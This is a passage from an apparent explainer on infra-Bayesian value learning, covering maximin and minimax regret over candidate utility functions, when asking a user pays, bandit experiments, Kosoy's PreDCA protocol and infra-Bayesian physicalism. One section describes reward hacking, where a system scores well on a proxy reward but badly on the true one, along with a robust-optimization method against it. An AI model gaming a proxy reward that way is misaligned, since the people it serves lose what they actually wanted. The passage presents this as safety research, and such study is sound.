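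Other decision rules have the same problem, though it can shift their choices in the opposite direction. A Bayesian who gives the candidates equal weight is indifferent at first, with an average of 0.45 for each option, but prefers B after the multiplication, by 2.7 to 1.8. Minimax regret, which *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) offers as a less conservative alternative to maximin, compares options by their largest shortfall from the best option under the same utility function. It is also indifferent at first, because each option's largest shortfall is 0.2. After the multiplication, A's is 2 and B's is still 0.2, so it picks B. Once θ2 is enlarged, it no longer affects the maximin choice but largely determines the minimax regret choice.

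Taylor's class of models can easily produce such a factor of ten. Under Boltzmann rationality, behaviour depends only on β times the differences in value. If one model in the class gives Dana a β of 10 and another gives her a β of 1, the same choices imply value differences ten times larger under the second model.

One repair is to rescale every candidate utility function so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, but the result then depends on which outcomes are on the list. If we add an option C that is worth 0 under θ1 and 0.3 under θ2, B's lowest rescaled value is 0.67 and A's is 0, so maximin picks B. If C is instead worth 0.4 under θ1 and 0 under θ2, A's lowest rescaled value is 0.6 and B's is 0, so maximin picks A. The assistant would not choose C in either case, because its lowest value is 0 in both. The limits on rewards in Lazzati and Metelli and in Armstrong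 and Mindermann don't fix the units, because a function divided by a thousand still lies within them.

A domain where all the candidates agree provides a better unit for comparing them. In the model of Dana's shopping, vegetables are worth 1 and ready meals 0 under every θ. Multiplying one candidate by 10 would make vegetables worth 10 under it and break the agreement. A print worth −2 is then as bad for Dana as two weeks of ready meals instead of vegetables, and one could ask her about that trade. The part of her preferences that the model specifies therefore sets the units for the part it leaves open. This doesn't work when the candidates share no such domain, which may be true of Demski's economist and hippie.

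Someone replying to the newcomer on the forum raised a related worry. The utility function that leads an agent to a good policy depends on how the agent makes decisions, so utilities that work well with maximin may look strange to the person, who would find it hard to check and correct them.

### Requiring every utility function to agree

Economists who study incomplete preferences avoid the problem of scale by comparing options under one utility function at a time. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) credits Robert Aumann with the first systematic treatment, in 1962. Completeness is the axiom that a person can rank any two options, and Aumann thought it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave conditions under which a set of utility functions represents preferences without it. The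 rule is that

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set.

In the table of A and B, θ1 favours A and θ2 favours B, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Multiplying θ2 by 10 makes no difference, because the rule never compares numbers from θ1 with numbers from θ2. However, the rule often gives no answer. For example, if the set contains both R and −R, the rule can't rank the concert, the evening at home or the dentist. Maximin ranks all three, but its ranking changed when the zero moved.

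The two rules never contradict each other outright. If A is at least as good as B under every function, A's lowest value is at least B's. An assistant could therefore rule out any option that is worse than some other option under every function, and use maximin only among the rest, where the units matter.

A person's beliefs can be incomplete, as can her tastes. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) uses a set of priors and a set of utility functions together, which is close to a credal set over pairs (ω, θ). Suppose the traveller's bus is on time with a probability of 0.7 or 0.95, and the taxi fare lowers her utility by 2 or 4. The taxi is better only if the probability is 0.7 and the fare lowers her utility by 2. The bus is better in the other three combinations. If one option must be better in all four combinations to be ranked higher,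 the two are unranked, while maximin picks the bus because its worst-case utility is 7 and the taxi's is 6. A credal set over pairs is more flexible than two separate sets because it can relate the person's values to what happens in the world. A value learner needs such a relation to get any evidence about θ.

The set can also describe someone whose preferences are incomplete. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets incomplete preferences as the unanimous verdict of a family of complete ones, and notes that a decision maker may consist of several agents. This fits Christiano's picture of a person as made up of interacting processes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. They recommend representations that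 make such hard choices explicit, including utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers.

If Dana has a gap of this kind between A and B, neither θ1 nor θ2 is her true value parameter, so maximin's guarantee for cases where the true state is in the set does not apply to her. Suppose A improves by 0.15 under both functions, to 0.75 and 0.45. She still has no preference, since B is still better under θ2, at 0.5. But A's lowest value is now above B's lowest value of 0.4, so an assistant that uses maximin switches from B to A for her.

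## How worst-case decisions are made, and when asking the person pays

An assistant that always plans for the worst-case utility function has a reason to learn more about the person in some decisions but not in others. The newcomer who asked about value learning suspected that it would never have one, because an answer seems only to rule out good cases that the assistant wasn't counting on anyway.

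### When a question raises the guarantee

In the following invented examples, the assistant can ask Dana a question before it decides, and the interruption costs her 0.05.

Suppose the assistant is booking her dinner. Her usual restaurant is worth 0.6. A new one is worth either 0.2 or 1.0, and the assistant has no probabilities for the two values. Asking her first reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05. If she would love the new restaurant, the assistant books it, for a value of 0.95. Otherwise it books the usual one, for 0.55. A maximin assistant doesn't ask, because asking guarantees only 0.55, while booking the usual restaurant without asking guarantees 0.60. Even without the 0.05 reduction, asking would only guarantee the same 0.60.

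Now suppose the assistant is booking Dana a train seat. Either the window seat is worth 1 to her and the aisle seat 0, or the reverse. Booking either seat guarantees 0, and choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees 0.50. Asking guarantees 0.95, so the assistant asks.

At the restaurant, Murphy doesn't need the assistant to be ignorant. His worst case is that the new restaurant is worth 0.2, and the assistant would book the usual one even if it knew that. On the train, Murphy depends on a wrong guess, which an answer prevents. In general, a free and truthful answer that reveals the value parameter θ raises the guarantee to

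the minimum over θ of the highest U(a, θ) that any action a achieves.

This is no improvement if some single θ would hold the assistant to its original guarantee even when the assistant knew that θ.

The restaurant result also depends on the assistant having no probabilities at all. Suppose it knows that the probability of Dana loving the new restaurant is at least 0.2. Asking then guarantees 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.63, which is more than the 0.60 it can guarantee without asking. Asking guarantees the most whenever the lower bound on that probability is between 1/8 and 7/8. Above 7/8, booking the new restaurant without asking guarantees more.

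An infra-Bayesian agent usually has a prior over several partial hypotheses, and this can also make a question worthwhile. Suppose the assistant gives equal weight to two hypotheses:

- H1: the new restaurant is worth 0.9 to Dana, and she will answer yes if asked whether she would like it.
- H2: the new restaurant is worth anything from 0.2 to 1.0, and she will answer no.

Murphy picks the worst case within each hypothesis, and the assistant averages the two results. The last two columns show what happens if H2 also leaves Dana's answer unspecified.

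| Plan | H1 | H2, she answers no | Average | H2, answer open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the usual restaurant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Book the new restaurant | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Ask, and book the new one only after a yes | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Ask, and book the usual one regardless | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With the original H2, asking raises the value from 0.60 to 0.70. If H2 doesn't constrain Dana's answer, Murphy can make her say yes to a restaurant worth 0.2. In that case, the best plan that includes asking ignores her answer, so the assistant doesn't ask.

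Asking can be the better choice even if H2 doesn't predict Dana's answer exactly. If H2 limits the probability of a yes to at most e, asking and following her answer is worth 0.70 − 0.2e, which is more than 0.60 when e is below 1/2. But this limit is an assumption about how Dana's answers relate to her tastes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing her behaviour cannot establish it. The newcomer's worry is therefore justified when the assistant's hypotheses don't connect what people say with what they value.

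### Paying to avoid evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility. An agent that sees the evidence before acting can choose the best action for each possible result, and the average value of those choices is never below that of the best single action chosen without the evidence.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that this can fail for a maximin agent. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

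If the agent learns which urn the coin selected and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's lower expectation is then −1, so the agent declines it. An agent that foresees this expects 0 if it learns the urn and 1 if it doesn't, so it would pay any amount below 1 not to find out.

This is the dilation problem again, and the infra-Bayesian update avoids it because the agent sticks to its plan to bet regardless of which urn the coin selects. Ye argues more generally in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that evidence adds to the plans an agent can follow without taking any away. Someone who will hear a weather forecast can plan to take an umbrella only if it predicts rain, but can still plan to take one regardless. More free evidence is therefore never worse for an agent that is certain to follow the plan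 it judged best beforehand, even if it doesn't maximize expected utility. Asking Dana a free question can't lower such an assistant's guarantee, though it may not raise it.

Bradley and Steele prefer to keep Bayes' rule and give up maximin. Their rule permits any option unless another is better under every distribution in the set. It sometimes permits paying to avoid evidence but never requires it. In the first restaurant example, it would permit the assistant to book either restaurant or to ask, so the assistant would need some other way to choose.

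### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

The program by Aryal and colleagues shows what maximin gains and loses in practice. They tested it on bandits, which are repeated choices between options ("arms") with random rewards. As a check, they gave it a belief state with a single a-measure, and its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step, for reasons the agent doesn't know. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would give, whereas an agent that always pulls arm 1 can average 0.5 less.

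Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one corner of the allowed range, and arm 1 is the better choice at some corners. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen arm 2. They stress that the infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here. Even if arm 1 gave a reward every time, it would stay with arm 2, because an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive.

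The "trap bandit" does involve learning, because the agent has to find out which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better in this sense, but no probabilities for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability of risk. Some greedily take the arm with the highest expected value, while others use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and takes the best arm under it. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

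| Probability that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
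| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a greedy Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's.

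These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. The expected loss from one pull of the trap is then 9.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median in risky worlds is equivalent to one such pull, and the misinformed Bayesian's is equivalent to more than 60. Under the same assumptions, the arm with the higher reward is worth pulling only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 10%, for example, would also have avoided the trap once it knew which arm had the higher reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence against confidently dismissing a serious risk, but it doesn't show that avoiding such mistakes requires Knightian uncertainty.

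The trap bandit has the same structure as the first restaurant example. One arm has a known value of 0.3, while the other is worth either 0.7 or about −9.3. Learning whether the world is risky wouldn't raise the guarantee above 0.3, so the agent would give up no reward to find out. In safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the 0.3 arm 99 times out of 100.

Aryal and colleagues also tested the program on Newcomb's problem, where an open box contains 1 and a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only the closed box. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. This is relevant to an assistant whose user can anticipate what it will do, but the test gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

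All these problems have finitely many outcomes and no states, which means one choice doesn't affect the options or rewards available at the next. Booking Dana a holiday changes what she can afford next month, so the program can't handle that choice. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds remain linear, which allows the agent to keep losing a constant amount per choice however long it runs.

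### Is Murphy too pessimistic?

*A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* calls Murphy a malevolent deity, and several readers of the infra-Bayesian posts have doubted that an agent should plan against such an opponent. One objected that in the worst case he might have a stroke within seconds, but he didn't choose his policies based on how they would do in that case. The reply was that the agent's prior can include a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn to rely on it.

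Some very vague hypotheses have no effect on decisions. Suppose the assistant gives 95% of its prior to a precise hypothesis about Dana's evening and 5% to one under which a meteor may destroy the town. If every restaurant has a guaranteed value of 0 under the meteor hypothesis, the choice depends only on the precise one. The meteor hypothesis matters only if some actions remain valuable under it, such as phoning her parents to say goodbye. If the call is worth 0.1 in that case, it adds 0.005 to the value of a plan, so the assistant suggests it only if it barely lowers the plan's value on a normal evening. If the assistant didn't weight the two hypotheses, it could suggest the call every evening.

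Paralysis comes from hypotheses under which a particular action might be disastrous, like the experiment that might destroy the world. A value learner may have many of these, because data from one domain can leave values in another unbounded. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.1 allows the new restaurant to be worth as little as −100 to Dana, perhaps because of an allergy, and a hypothesis with weight 0.9 makes it worth 1.0. Booking it has a value of 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so the assistant always books the usual one. Asking Dana can end the paralysis. If both hypotheses imply that she says yes only when she would prefer the new restaurant, asking has a value of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.91.

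The newcomer also thought Murphy was harsher than nature. Neglected things tend to fall apart, but not usually in the most harmful way. On a quiz with five options per question, random guessing scores 20% on average, but Murphy can reduce the score to 0 if the agent chooses answers by a fixed rule. The agent can recover the 20% by randomising, as with the train seats, but randomising doesn't help against every threat. The newcomer's example was a minefield left after a war, which is worse than a wasteland. A modeller who thinks such outcomes need special causes has to write this into the hypothesis, or Murphy may choose them.

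Another reader asked why an agent in mostly harmless conditions shouldn't just be Bayesian. The safe worlds of the trap bandit support this objection, since caution lowered the agent's score by almost 40 there. But the Bayesian agents in those worlds had a prior that contained the truth and gave the right probability of risk, and a learner that models a person can't count on its prior doing either.

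Another objection is that when people check the assistant's utility function and correct it, they can bring back decisions they don't want. Suppose Dana likes trying new places and wants the assistant to book the new restaurant, even though it may be worth only 0.2. A maximin assistant with accurate values books her usual restaurant instead. Somebody could change that by raising the new restaurant's lowest recorded value above the usual one's 0.6. But Dana would then see a meal she hated ranked above her usual dinner, and if she corrected this, the assistant would go back to booking the usual restaurant.

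The newcomer replied that a successful value learner's utility function must match the person's, except for its scale and zero point, so it should make sense to her. The critic asked whether this was a requirement or a guarantee. It can be a requirement if the designer adjusts the credal set instead of the values. For instance, if the assistant knows that the probability of Dana loving the new restaurant is above 1/2, maximin ranks it above her usual one without changing her true values.

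The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic decision rule, which gives weight t to an option's best case and 1 − t to its worst. Under this rule, the assistant in the first restaurant example asks when t is between 1/8 and 7/8. With a lower t it books the usual restaurant without asking, and with a higher t it books the new one. Infra-Bayesian researchers have considered this kind of rule, which they call "mesomism", because it still allows an agent to learn in many environments, unlike some alternatives to maximin. However, someone has to choose t, and Dana's tastes don't determine how optimistic her assistant should be.

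### Minimax regret and choosing what to ask

Minimax regret gives a more direct reason to ask. It judges each option by its largest shortfall from the best option under the same utility function. In the first restaurant example, choosing either restaurant has a regret of up to 0.4, and tossing a coin between them has a regret of 0.2. Asking has a regret of 0.05 whatever Dana answers, so the assistant asks. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* defends the rule on the ground that it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would do better under that function. Maximin also counts bad outcomes that no policy could improve.

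An infra-Bayesian assistant can use minimax regret without changing its decision rule. If only Dana's values are uncertain, the designer subtracts from each candidate utility function the highest value that any policy achieves under it. The best possible value is then 0 under every θ, so the policy with the highest guarantee is the one with the smallest maximum regret. The subtraction moves each candidate's zero but doesn't change its scale or the preferences it represents, so the problem of scale remains.

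*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* also tests how to choose questions. Each action in each situation has an unknown reward within a known range. Each question asks whether one reward is above the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. People find such numbers hard to judge, so the question can instead offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. One strategy always asks about the widest range. Another, called "current solution", also accounts for how much each reward matters by multiplying the width of its range by how often the reward would come up, either under the policy the system currently prefers or under the rival policy against which that policy has the most regret.

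The researchers ran these strategies on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The current-solution strategy, combined with minimax regret, found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, the total width of the ranges was still 68% of the original, compared with 16% when the system asked about the widest range. The system could therefore identify the best policy while most of the rewards remained uncertain.

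They then tried a problem with 900 unknown rewards, in which the system divides computing resources between two servers. Minimax regret with the current-solution strategy needed about 200 questions to bring regret almost to zero, and those questions covered only 12% of the rewards. With the same strategy, maximin's questions covered about 68% and led to worse policies. Minimax regret also achieved higher guaranteed value, which maximin is designed to maximise, except during the first few questions on the random problems. Its questions were more useful, so its guaranteed value rose faster.

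An assistant that follows this approach could leave Dana's taste in opera unknown until a decision depended on it. But the simulated users in these tests always answered correctly, which assumes a link between answers and values. H2, which left her answer open, lacked that link. The tests were also small, because the time needed to calculate minimax regret exactly grows quickly with problem size.

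### Planning for the worst reward model

Recent work on reward hacking applies maximin to reward functions on a larger scale. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts with a proxy and a reference policy, which is a known way of behaving. The candidates are all the reward functions that have a correlation of r with the proxy, and the same mean and spread as each other, across the situations and actions the reference policy produces. Fixing the mean and spread fixes the units, much as Dana's food purchases did.

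Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the worst case. Let m be a policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let χ² measure how far the policy's behaviour departs from the reference. If the policy stays within situations and actions that the reference policy sometimes produces, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

r·m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

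again in standard deviations. For example, suppose r is 0.6 and two policies both have m = 1. If χ² is 1.25 for the first policy, its guaranteed improvement is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If χ² is 2 for the second, the result is 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it may be worse than the reference. The two policies look equally good by the proxy, but the second relies more on behaviour for which the proxy is poor evidence.

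The correlation places no limit on the true reward in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the reward there can be arbitrarily bad under the worst candidate. The proxy is a partial model that fits one domain, and maximin keeps the system inside that domain. Liu and colleagues recognise that this can make a policy too cautious. They address this by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration in a traffic problem. The system can then use what it learns about the weights in familiar situations to limit the possible reward in unfamiliar ones.

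The method was tested in five simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model. It had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that optimises the proxy with a penalty for deviating from the reference policy, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. The version that assumes known features did best when the worst case also had to be a weighted sum of those features. It did worse when the evaluation used features missing from its training, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions.

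The worst-case results exclude trajectories that enter situations the reference policy never visited, though Liu and colleagues report how often this happened. They say there is no principled way to choose r, and they used the value that gave the best worst-case return. Their system cannot ask anyone about the true reward, so in unfamiliar situations it depends on the assumption about features.

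## How a utility function could be read off from an agent in the world

An assistant that can't question Dana needs another way to infer her values from what she does. Under PreDCA, a protocol Kosoy proposed in 2022, the assistant would model the whole world, find Dana in it as a running program, and work out which utility function that program is unusually good at optimizing. PreDCA is the most developed attempt to connect infra-Bayesian hypotheses with the inference of a user's values. It is still a design, with some parts defined exactly and others only sketched.

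### Hypotheses about physics and computations

Most theories of learning agents are Cartesian, meaning that they sharply separate the agent from its environment and describe the world through the agent's actions and observations. This is awkward for value learning because the assistant's utility function would be about its own orders and camera images, while Dana's would be about what she does and sees. The two functions have different domains, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to agree. A Cartesian agent also most naturally cares about what it observes, whereas Dana cares about her mother even when her mother is out of sight.

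PreDCA therefore rests on a different theory, which Kosoy and Appel published as *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* in late 2021. In this theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about two things:

- Φ is the set of possible states, or whole histories, of the physical world.
- Γ is a set of "computational universes". Each one is a table that lists an output for every program, such as 63 for the program that multiplies 7 by 9. Γ includes tables with wrong entries, because nobody knows the output of every program.

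The joint belief is a set of distributions over pairs of one element from Φ and one from Γ. (Kosoy and Appel use a slight generalization of credal sets, and losses instead of utilities, but neither difference matters for the examples here.) The belief can relate the two elements of a pair. For instance, it can include that the number on a calculator's display is the output of the program the calculator has just run.

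Each hypothesis may have its own Φ, so one may describe the world as people and tennis balls, another as atoms, and a third as quantum fields. Γ is the same for all of them, and utility depends only on which programs the world runs and what they output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the view behind this as computationalist, meaning that something exists if the universe carries out the corresponding computation anywhere, in any way.

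In this scheme, a selfish Dana would want the world to run her own program with a hot bath and a good meal as its inputs. If she also cared about others, she would want it to run programs that amount to a friendly society. Her values could then stay the same when physicists replaced atoms with quantum fields in their theories, which would solve the problem Kosoy and Demski had argued about. But she would also have to value a simulated friend as much as one made of flesh. Filan asked Kosoy whether someone could want chairs if the universe is classical but sofas if it is quantum, and Kosoy answered that a computationalist can't have that preference.

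### Which programs the world runs

The bridge transform turns a hypothesis of this kind into a belief about which programs the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

For example, let D be the program "what Dana does when she wakes up and sees rain". The hypothesis doesn't specify whether D outputs "umbrella" or "no umbrella", but it does specify how likely a wet umbrella is to be standing in the hall that evening. The umbrella may be wet even if Dana left it at home, because her mother sometimes borrows it.

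| | Wet umbrella in the hall | No wet umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| If D outputs "umbrella" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If D outputs "no umbrella" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The overlap adds up to 0.4. That much of the probability could be the same whatever D outputs, so the world runs D with a probability of at least 0.6. This lower limit would be 0 if the two rows were identical and 1 if they had no overlap. Since running D means that Dana exists and has woken up to rain, we can use the same calculation to find people in a hypothesis and determine what they perceive.

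Formally, the transform produces beliefs about triples (γ, α, φ). Here γ is the true table of outputs, φ is the physical state, and α is the set of tables that the physical facts leave open. The world runs a program if every table in α gives it the same output. A distribution over triples is allowed if it passes two tests:

- γ always belongs to α.
- Suppose we replace each γ with another table according to any fixed scheme, and discard the cases in which the new table is outside α. What remains must still be compatible with the original hypothesis.

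The second test expresses the idea that nothing physical depends on which table in α is the true one. It also rules out any hypothesis under which a program's output is certain even though nothing in the world has computed it.

The bridge transform needs partial hypotheses. Kosoy says that applying it to an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives the useless answer that more or less every program is always running. A Bayesian who is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no other output to compare 4 with, whereas someone with an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the output open and examine each possibility.

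The transform turns both a hypothesis about atoms and a hypothesis about people into beliefs about which programs run and what they output, so the physical states are no longer needed. A modeller can then give each hypothesis a prior weight and evaluate the same utility function under both.

### Finding the user

PreDCA stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. To test whether a person, Dana, is a precursor, the AI takes a hypothesis, imposes some other policy on Dana's program, and checks whether the world still runs the AI's own program. Dana counts as a precursor if she switched the AI on. A cat that could have chewed through the power cable also counts, as do distant aliens who could have invaded before anyone built the AI.

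Imposing a policy means keeping only the distributions in which the program's outputs match it. If the hypothesis is already certain that Dana switches the AI on, imposing a policy in which she doesn't leaves no distributions, and the test breaks down. Kosoy suggests running the test on vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Dana's choice open and are not much more complicated to state.

A classifier then has to distinguish Dana from the cat and the aliens. One criterion is causal closeness. Dana sees almost every symbol on the AI's display as soon as it appears, so the AI's actions carry a lot of information about what she observes next. An alien would learn of them much later or not at all. Kosoy would also use a rough model of the human brain and a measure of each precursor's intelligence. She has no concrete plan for making this classifier good enough, since it needs knowledge from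 outside computer science.

The classifier also has to reject hypotheses in which someone hostile is simulating the AI. A Cartesian agent needs a long description to locate its own camera among the quantum fields, and simulators could give their version a much shorter one. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy explained that saving a hundred bits would make the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable to an agent that favours simple hypotheses. The simulators could then control what the agent expects from its actions. Physicalist hypotheses don't need the long description, so the simulators lose most of this advantage. PreDCA also discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

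Kosoy thinks this filter may be unnecessary. She conjectures that two physicalist agents that start from similar priors and can each see what the other sees will reach compatible beliefs. The AI would then never believe a simulation hypothesis that Dana had no reason to believe. But she notes that the theorem might require the two agents to have similar utility functions, which would be circular, since the protocol is supposed to make them similar.

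### Scoring a utility function

Once the AI has found Dana's program, it scores each candidate utility function U by

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{π∼ξ}[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)].

The symbols mean the following:

- ∝ means "is proportional to".
- K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U.
- G is the agent, here Dana. ⌈G⌉ is her program, which fixes where she is in the world, and G* is the policy she actually follows.
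- ξ is a probability distribution over all the policies she could have followed, and π is a policy drawn at random from it.
- U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility to expect if the program in Dana's place followed π. It is calculated in the infra-Bayesian way, as a worst case within each hypothesis and an average over the prior.

The denominator is therefore the probability that a random policy would do at least as well on U as Dana's own. A candidate utility function scores highly if it has a short description and few random policies do as well on it as hers. Kosoy calls the negative logarithm of the denominator g and treats it as a measure of intelligence. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 2^(g − K(U)). A program with a high g − K(U) for some U is strongly agent-like, so this quantity also helps distinguish people from tables and rocks.

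Suppose a market stall displays eight vegetables every day, exactly one of them red. Dana buys one vegetable a day for ten days and picks the red one on eight of those days. A random policy picks each of the eight vegetables with equal probability. The code lengths in the table are made up.

| What Dana wants | K(U) | Chance that a random policy does as well | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
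| As many red vegetables as possible | 10 | 1 in 470,000 | 18.8 | 8.8 |
| Red ones, except for the two others she picked | 25 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 30 | 5 |
| Exactly those ten vegetables | 40 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 30 | −10 |
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| As few red vegetables as possible | 11 | almost 1 | 0 | −11 |

Under the formula, the first candidate is about 14 times as probable as the second, so the two other picks are probably mistakes. The first candidate is also almost a million times as probable as its opposite in the last row.

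The formula treats a utility function as better supported the better Dana does according to it, which rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that aims for the worst outcome. This is a precise version of the kind of normative assumption they said a learner needs. It allows for occasional errors without anyone having to list them, but systematic errors are harder to handle. If Dana orders a takeaway every night and wishes she didn't, the formula implies that she wants takeaways unless some simple utility function makes better sense of her life as a whole.

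The formula handles some false beliefs well because U(⌈G⌉, π) covers every world in the prior, not just one day's events. The man who took anchovies by mistake was following a policy of taking the can he reads as tuna, which gets him tuna in most possible worlds. But the worst-case calculation evaluates Dana's policy as though she, too, were planning against Murphy. If she enjoys taking a chance on new restaurants, her policy may look like a poor way to get good dinners, and a utility function that values novelty may score higher.

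The result depends heavily on ξ. One reader of the proposal objected that if random policies are all equally probable and Dana makes enough choices, her utility function could come out as "do exactly what this brain would do". In the market example, each extra day adds 3 bits to that candidate's g and nothing to its length, while "as many red vegetables as possible" gains only about 1.7 bits a day if she keeps picking red 80% of the time. After enough days, the brain candidate's advantage in g outweighs the length of its description, however long that is.

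Kosoy and Appel suggest making ξ a simplicity prior, under which policies with short descriptions are more probable. The policy of acting as this brain does then has a probability of about 2 to the minus the length of its description. Its g can't be much more than that length, so the absurd candidate loses its advantage. But "always take the red one" is also a short policy, so Dana no longer gets much credit for following it. With this kind of ξ, a goal stands out only if it is much easier to state than to achieve, like winning at chess. (ξ would also have to penalize long running times, since a short program could in principle find perfect moves by searching every possible game.)

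The score depends on which program the AI identifies as Dana, so it is not purely about outward behaviour. In Kosoy's theory, an agent's policy can also include how it runs calculations on a computer, which she compares to conscious thought. This fits Armstrong's argument, in reply to his critic, that a learner could look inside the person.

### Acting on the inferred function

PreDCA infers Dana's utility function from her program as it was before the AI existed. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing her into someone easier to please. The drawback is that if Dana changes her mind about something important next year, the AI will respect the change only to the extent that doing so scores well under her earlier utility function.

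The AI will usually have several hypotheses about the world, each with its own candidate for the user and that user's values. Kosoy first suggests normalizing the utility functions "somehow" and combining them, which raises the problem of scale again. Her alternative is a vote that weights each hypothesis by its prior probability. The AI would choose a lottery over policies such that no rival policy would beat the lottery on average in a weighted majority vote. Voting uses only each function's ranking of the policies, so the functions' units don't matter.

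One weakness Kosoy lists is that an AI confident in its inference would defer to Dana only as much as the inferred utility function requires. If the classifier had mistakenly picked Dana's landlord, the AI would give her protests only as much weight as his utility function did. Kosoy also acknowledges that the definition of a precursor may have holes.

Physicalist Superimitation, a later alignment proposal, builds on the same theory. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, infra-Bayesian physicalism provides the framework the proposal needs.

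### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, an agent's utility can never fall when the world runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle and consider it the theory's most objectionable feature. It means an agent can't want a program not to run.

Kosoy illustrated it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent may prefer either room to the other, but having neither experience must be its worst outcome and having both its best. More generally, death is the worst thing that can happen to a selfish agent of this kind, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything.

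The reason is that the bridge transform gives a lower limit on the probability that the world runs a program, but never an upper limit below 1. In the umbrella example, the probability was at least 0.6 and could have been 1. Kosoy explained to Filan that any description of the world might be a coarse summary of a finer one, and the finer one might contain more programs. For example, something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people.

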